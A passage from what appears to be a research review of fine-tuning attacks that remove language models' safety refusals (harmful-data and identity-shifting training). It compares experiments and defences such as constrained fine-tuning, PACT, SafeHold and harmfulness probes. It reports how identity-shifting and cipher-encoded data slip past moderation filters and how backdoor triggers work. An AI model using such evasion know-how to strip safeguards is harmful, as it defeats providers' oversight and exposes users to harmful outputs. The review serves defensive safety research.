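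But the two tests differ in several ways. Qi and colleagues used short, fixed openings, the original 330 requests and GPT-4 as the judge. Leong and colleagues used sampled refusals of varying length, their own shorter requests and Llama Guard 2. Running the base model through the second test would settle whether the gap is real.

### An opposite result on Llama 3

In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) forced refusals on newer models and found the reverse order for the two attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single pass on about 5,000 examples of either kind and used GPT-4o to judge its answers. They measured how often each model refused and how often it gave a harmful answer after an opening they imposed.

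| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers overall | Answers that open with a refusal | Harmful after a forced refusal | Harmful after a forced non-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 8.7% | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87% |
| After harmful data | 96% | 3.7% | 78% | 97.3% |
| After identity-shifting data | 73% | 17.3% | 5% | 87.3% |

The columns are connected. With $H$ for a harmful answer and $R$ for an opening refusal, the law of total probability gives

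$$P(H) = P(H \mid R)\,P(R) + P(H \mid \text{no } R)\,P(\text{no } R)$$

For ISA this comes to 0.05 × 0.173 + 0.873 × 0.827 ≈ 0.73, which matches the measured total. Answers that begin by refusing contribute less than 0.01 of that. The match is less close for the aligned model, where the sum is 0.11 and the measured rate is 0.087, so a forced opening may not have exactly the same effect as one the model generates on its own.

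In this experiment, ISA affects almost only the first words of a refusal. The model rarely starts to refuse, but once a refusal is in place, it keeps to it nearly as well as before the attack. Fine-tuning on harmful data disrupts both the first words and what follows them. Converted to NURs, the results are about 0.07 for ISA and 0.81 for harmful data, whereas Leong and colleagues found both attacks near 0.5, with ISA the worse of the two.

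Two other models behaved like Llama 3. With a forced refusal, harmful-data training still led to harmful answers 87% of the time on Gemma-2-9B and 93% on Mistral-7B, compared with 14% and 17% for ISA. The choice of model could explain the conflict, but Llama-2-7B-Chat would then be the exception.

The amount of training is a more likely explanation. Leong and colleagues trained on ten examples for five passes. In the other study, ten examples did almost nothing. Attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 9% before training, 10% after training on harmful data and 8% after ISA. The effect on continuation also changed with the number of examples. After 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 39% of the time without a forced refusal but only 6% with one, so the damage was still shallow. After 1,000 examples, the rate with a forced refusal was 65% for harmful data and 3% for ISA. On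 Gemma, ISA with 1,000 examples gave 53% without a forced refusal and 32% with one, an NUR of 0.6. That is close to what Leong and colleagues saw, but the NUR dropped to about 0.3 with 5,000 examples.

The two studies also used different identity data. Leong and colleagues used the original ten conversations, several of which consist of the model declaring its new identity. Kazdan and colleagues took thousands of ordinary requests and answers from a public dataset and gave each answer the same obedient opening. Because a chat model can already write the rest of such an answer, the opening may be nearly all it learns from this data. The original ten conversations may teach something else. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) presents evidence that their effect comes from how the set is composed and not from the new identity.

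Differences in prefix and judge seem less likely to explain the reversal. Kazdan and colleagues forced only a brief apology, while Leong and colleagues forced refusals of up to 50 tokens, and a model should be more likely to keep refusing after a longer refusal. A stricter judge would raise the figures for both attacks, unless it was stricter about one model's style of answer.

Chance is harder to rule out. *LoX* (2025), a paper on a defence against fine-tuning attacks, reports three runs of ISA on one version of Mistral-7B, with attack success rates of 68%, 0% and 42%. Its runs on Llama-2-7B varied less, between 78% and 90% in one setting, but those figures measure harmful answers overall, not what follows a refusal.

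Training Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct several times each on both versions of the identity data would distinguish between most of these explanations. Until then, the claim that ISA damages the continuation more than EHA does is supported for only one model and one set of ten examples. Both teams found that harmful data can damage the continuation, so that claim has much better support.

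### Refusals that break off by themselves

In all these tests the experimenter supplied the refusal. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 300 harmful coding examples and then looked at refusals that the model started by itself. They sorted 110 harmful requests by how likely the model was to open with a refusal, then counted the answers that began by refusing but went on to give harmful content.

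| Initial refusal probability | Requests | Refusals that turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

About two-thirds of the answers ended in harmful content even where the model was almost certain to begin with a refusal. Forcing the opening therefore doesn't cause refusals to break off.

The three groups account for all 110 requests, so the probability of a refusal opening never fell below 0.3 for this model. Yet when Tian and colleagues trained the same base model on general harmful examples, the average probability of a refusal opening fell to 0.05 on a different set of requests. The tests are not identical, but they suggest that one harmful dataset can remove the opening while another keeps it and damages the text that follows, even though both datasets would count as explicit harmful attacks.

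## Do the two attacks need different defences?

Leong and colleagues called for varied defences because the two attacks damage the model in different ways, but different damage doesn't necessarily require different defences. Two attacks can differ inside a model and still depend on the same change in its output, and a defence that blocks this change would stop both. A provider can intervene when the data arrives, during training, while the finished model answers requests, or afterwards, by repairing a model that has stopped refusing.

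### Screening the data

The attacks differ most clearly in how easily a provider can spot their data. Kazdan and colleagues ran their training sets through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged 90% of the harmful set but only 14% of the identity-shifting set. The filter also flagged 10% of the ordinary data they built the identity-shifting set from, so most of the 14% would have been flagged without the attack.

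In a set of thousands of examples, a rise from 10% to 14% in the share flagged is too large to be chance, but a provider never sees the unmodified version to compare. Harmless datasets on different subjects could easily differ by as much. OpenAI does not publish its limit, so Kazdan and colleagues assume that a provider rejects a dataset once the filter flags more than 15% of it. The identity-shifting set just passes under that rule, and a much lower limit would block ordinary customers too.

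A rule that detects new identities would probably catch the original ten conversations, since each one announces the identity. This would be a separate defence, much as Leong and colleagues recommended, but an attacker could try to evade it by rewording the announcement. Kazdan and colleagues also tested a dataset that hides harmful examples in a cipher, and the filter flagged none of it. *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026) reports that ordinary-looking data can also weaken a model's refusals.

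An attack can still fail after its training data passes screening. When Kazdan and colleagues tried both attacks on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the harmful data but accepted the identity-shifting data. After training on that data, the model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of requests, down from 8.6%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly.

Testing the finished model, as Microsoft does before deployment, doesn't depend on what the fine-tuning data looks like. Both attacks produce models that comply with plainly worded harmful requests, so the same test should catch both. Such a test would be less useful against a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a request contains a secret trigger. Qi and colleagues (2024) trained a backdoor into Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of harmful requests without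 the trigger and 90.9% with it.

### Limiting what training can change

Qi and colleagues also designed a defence around shallow safety alignment, the tendency of safety training to act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. If an attack has to change those tokens, a provider can let training change them only slightly. Their method replaces the usual fine-tuning objective with

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

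Here $D$ is the customer's data, $x$ is a request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of its training answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token. The model being trained gives $y_t$ probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the aligned model gives it probability $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The constant $\beta_t$ controls how soon training stops pushing on position $t$. Let $r$ be the ratio of the two probabilities, so that $r=10$ means the token has become ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model. The push on the token is then the ordinary fine-tuning push multiplied by

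$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start $r$ is 1, so $w_t$ is also 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more likely, $w_t$ shrinks, and it shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is large. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which gives these weights:

| Token's probability compared with the aligned model | First token | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
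|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 times | 0.06 | 0.000002 | 0.67 |

In a well-aligned model, a compliant opening to a harmful request is extremely unlikely. Its probability would have to grow many thousandfold to overtake that of "I cannot", and by then the constraint has shrunk the training updates almost to zero. Ordinary tasks usually need much smaller changes to the opening words, so the constraint interferes with them less.

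Qi and colleagues tested the objective on both attacks, using 100 harmful pairs for the explicit one. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Attack data | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Identity-shifting | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
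| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Harmful examples | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Identity-shifting | 0% | 83.6% | 9.1% |

This is the strongest evidence against the need for separate defences. The defence used the same settings for both attacks, so the provider doesn't have to know which one it is facing. It also cut the backdoor attack's success rate on Llama from 90.9% to 10.9%, though it worked somewhat less well against identity-shifting data on both models. The result fits everything Leong and colleagues found inside the model, because both attacks still have to change how answers begin.

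In most of the tests, the constraint only slightly reduced performance on the customer's task. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama scored 50.1 on that task with the constraint and 51.7 without it, while its attack success rate was 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it. The largest loss was in mathematics, where the constraint lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

The constraint worked surprisingly well, given that both attacks can also damage a model's ability to finish a refusal and the objective barely restricts the later tokens. This may be because neither dataset trains the model to abandon a refusal it has started, and the damage is a side effect of the large updates needed to change the opening. The constraint prevents those updates. Forcing the constrained models to begin with a refusal, then checking whether they finish it, would test this explanation.

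### Harder tests and newer methods

The objective did much worse on newer models and heavier attacks. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) mixed 500 harmful examples with 4,500 ordinary ones and trained for three passes. With the objective in place, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave harmful answers to between 45.5% and 80% of the requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, depending on the ordinary task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 78.5%, not far below the 87% it reached with no defence.

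On Qwen, the constraint also eliminated the benefit of fine-tuning on mathematics. Accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.6% before it. The amount of training may explain part of the failure, because $w_t$ gets very small but never reaches zero, and Wang and colleagues made about 7,500 weight updates. They also used different models and a different judge.

No Two Devils Alike proposes its own defence, PACT, which protects particular words instead of particular positions. PACT compares an aligned model with its base version on harmful requests and picks the 50 tokens whose probability safety training raised the most, including "I", "cannot" and "assistant". During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's predictions for these tokens close to the aligned model's throughout the answer.

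The aligned model isn't always a good reference, though. Given the first half of a harmful training answer, it no longer predicts a refusal either. PACT therefore mixes in the aligned model's predictions without the request in its input. In a test on Qwen, this step reduced HarmBench attack success from 51.5% to 10.5%. With the complete method, attack success was between 13.5% and 29.5% on Qwen, and 0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

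SafeHold, which Tian and colleagues introduced in November 2026, also trains the model to finish its refusals. The provider chooses eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal. Every weight update then combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}+0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}+1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The first is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. The second measures how far the model has moved from the aligned model in predicting the first token of its answers to the eight requests. The third trains the model to produce the whole standard refusal.

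Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on three benchmarks of harmful programming requests. SafeHold lowered the average attack success rate from 95.1% to 23.1%. The rate for the aligned models before the attack was 52.0%, so the extra refusal training made them safer on these requests than they were originally. Results varied by model, and rates on Mistral-7B were higher, between 32% and 45%.

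When the third loss covered only the first word of the refusal, the average rate was 61.7%. This seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' success in protecting five tokens, but their objective limits what the model can learn from every training example. SafeHold instead lets the model learn freely from the harmful data and adds refusals to counteract the damage.

Neither PACT nor SafeHold has a published test on identity-shifting data. SafeHold seems more likely to work there. Identity-shifting data contains only harmless requests, which the aligned model is unlikely to refuse, so PACT would have little refusal behaviour to preserve. SafeHold uses its own harmful requests and would keep training the model to refuse them whatever data the customer uploaded.

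The evidence for another method, freezing some of the model's weights, covers only the identity-shifting attack. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated that attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Freezing the bottom six layers and the table that turns tokens into vectors cut the rate of harmful answers from 99.8% to 1.15%. Freezing three layers left it at 79.6%. They present this as evidence about forgetting, not as a defence, and did not try it against harmful examples.

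A provider can also protect the opening of an answer without changing the training. Kazdan and colleagues had the aligned model write the first 15 tokens of each answer, usually about a sentence, and let the fine-tuned model continue. On Llama and Gemma models, this reduced the success rate of attacks with harmless-looking data, including the identity-shifting attack, from 37–73% to 10–17%.

The method looks much less promising against harmful data, because in the same team's forced-refusal tests the model trained on such data usually went on to comply, while the identity-shifted model rarely did. The difference between the attacks therefore matters for this defence, although Leong and colleagues' results on Llama 2 suggest that the identity-shifted model would be harder to protect.

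### Watching the requests

Leong and colleagues proposed a defence that should cover both attacks. Their harmfulness probes at layers 14 to 16 stayed accurate in both attacked models, so a provider could use them to detect and block harmful requests, even if the model would comply. The defence needs no separate classifier and adds almost no computation.

The main difficulty is choosing the score at which to block a request. Probes kept their accuracy when Tsatsos reused them on later versions of a model, but a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. The false alarm rate on harmless prompts that sounded harmful also rose, from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on reasoning models trained from them.

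None of those models had been attacked, and an attack can turn the harmfulness direction much further than the 35° or less that Tsatsos measured. After harmful fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues measured an average rotation of 54° across their five models, and 72° in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If rotation were the only change, a turn of 72° would shrink the gap in an old probe's scores to about 31% of its original size. Even where an old probe still ranks requests well, as it often did for Lee and colleagues, a provider would have to reset the cut-off for each customer's model.

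A simpler solution is to run each request through the original aligned model as well and read the probe there. A customer's fine-tuning doesn't affect that copy, so the choice of attack doesn't matter. This requires an extra pass over each request, which removes much of the probe's advantage over a separate classifier. Neither arrangement helps if the customer has downloaded the weights, because the customer can leave the probe out.

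Leong and colleagues were more doubtful about steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's vectors to push it towards refusing. They argued that the upper layers of an attacked model tend to override signals from earlier layers, but they did not test steering. Lee and colleagues brought back most refusals in their patching experiment, which gives some reason to think steering could work. However, patching replaces the whole vector, and adding a single direction may be too weak to bring back most refusals.

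### Repairing the model

Refusals lost to the identity-shifting attack can be easy to restore. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the ten original conversations, and the share of harmful requests it handled safely fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained the attacked model for ten passes on ten harmful requests, paired with refusals it had written before the attack. This raised the share to about 99%.

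They call this spurious forgetting: the model still has the knowledge it needs but no longer applies it to the task. Ten examples are far too few to teach safety from nothing, so much of what the model had learned must have survived. The repair may still be shallow, since ten refusals could restore the opening words of a refusal without restoring the ability to resist a harmful continuation. A model trained only on refusals may also start refusing harmless requests, so a provider would need to check for both problems.

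A similar repair might work after harmful fine-tuning, but the evidence is less encouraging. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of removing refusals from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned one version of each model on harmful answers and trained another by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a second model rewards the harmful ones. They edited the weights of the third version directly to suppress a direction in the model's vectors associated with refusal.

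All three versions scored close to the maximum for harmfulness, but the models trained by reinforcement learning could still judge almost as well as the aligned models that a request broke safety policy and that an assistant should refuse it. The fine-tuned models largely lost this ability, and their internal vectors had moved furthest from the originals. Kabir and Tiganj also tried to restore refusals by putting the aligned model's refusal direction back, and they describe the damage from fine-tuning as spread out and difficult to repair.

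These results support the general idea that equally harmful models can need different repairs. But they provide little evidence about the two attacks, because Kabir and Tiganj did not test identity-shifting. Their fine-tuned Llama had also lost much of its general ability. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%, fell from 73.9% to 42.4%. Some of its poor judgement about harmful requests may therefore come from this general damage rather than from a particular way of breaking refusals.

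One of their contrasts also holds for only one of the two models. Kabir and Tiganj added a reminder to reflect on safety before answering and scored harmfulness again, from 1 to 5:

| Model | Harmful fine-tuning, without and with reminder | Reinforcement learning, without and with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.8 → 4.1 | 5.0 → 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.9 → 2.5 | 5.0 → 2.7 |

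No Two Devils Alike calls the fine-tuned models' response to the reminder "negligible". That is a fair description of Qwen, but the fine-tuned Llama improved by 2.4 points, slightly more than the version trained by reinforcement learning.

A direct comparison would take little compute. Researchers could fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat separately with each attack, choose versions with similar harmfulness scores, and train each on the same ten refusals. If the identity-shifted model recovered and the other did not, the two attacks would need different repairs, even if a single constraint during training could have prevented both.
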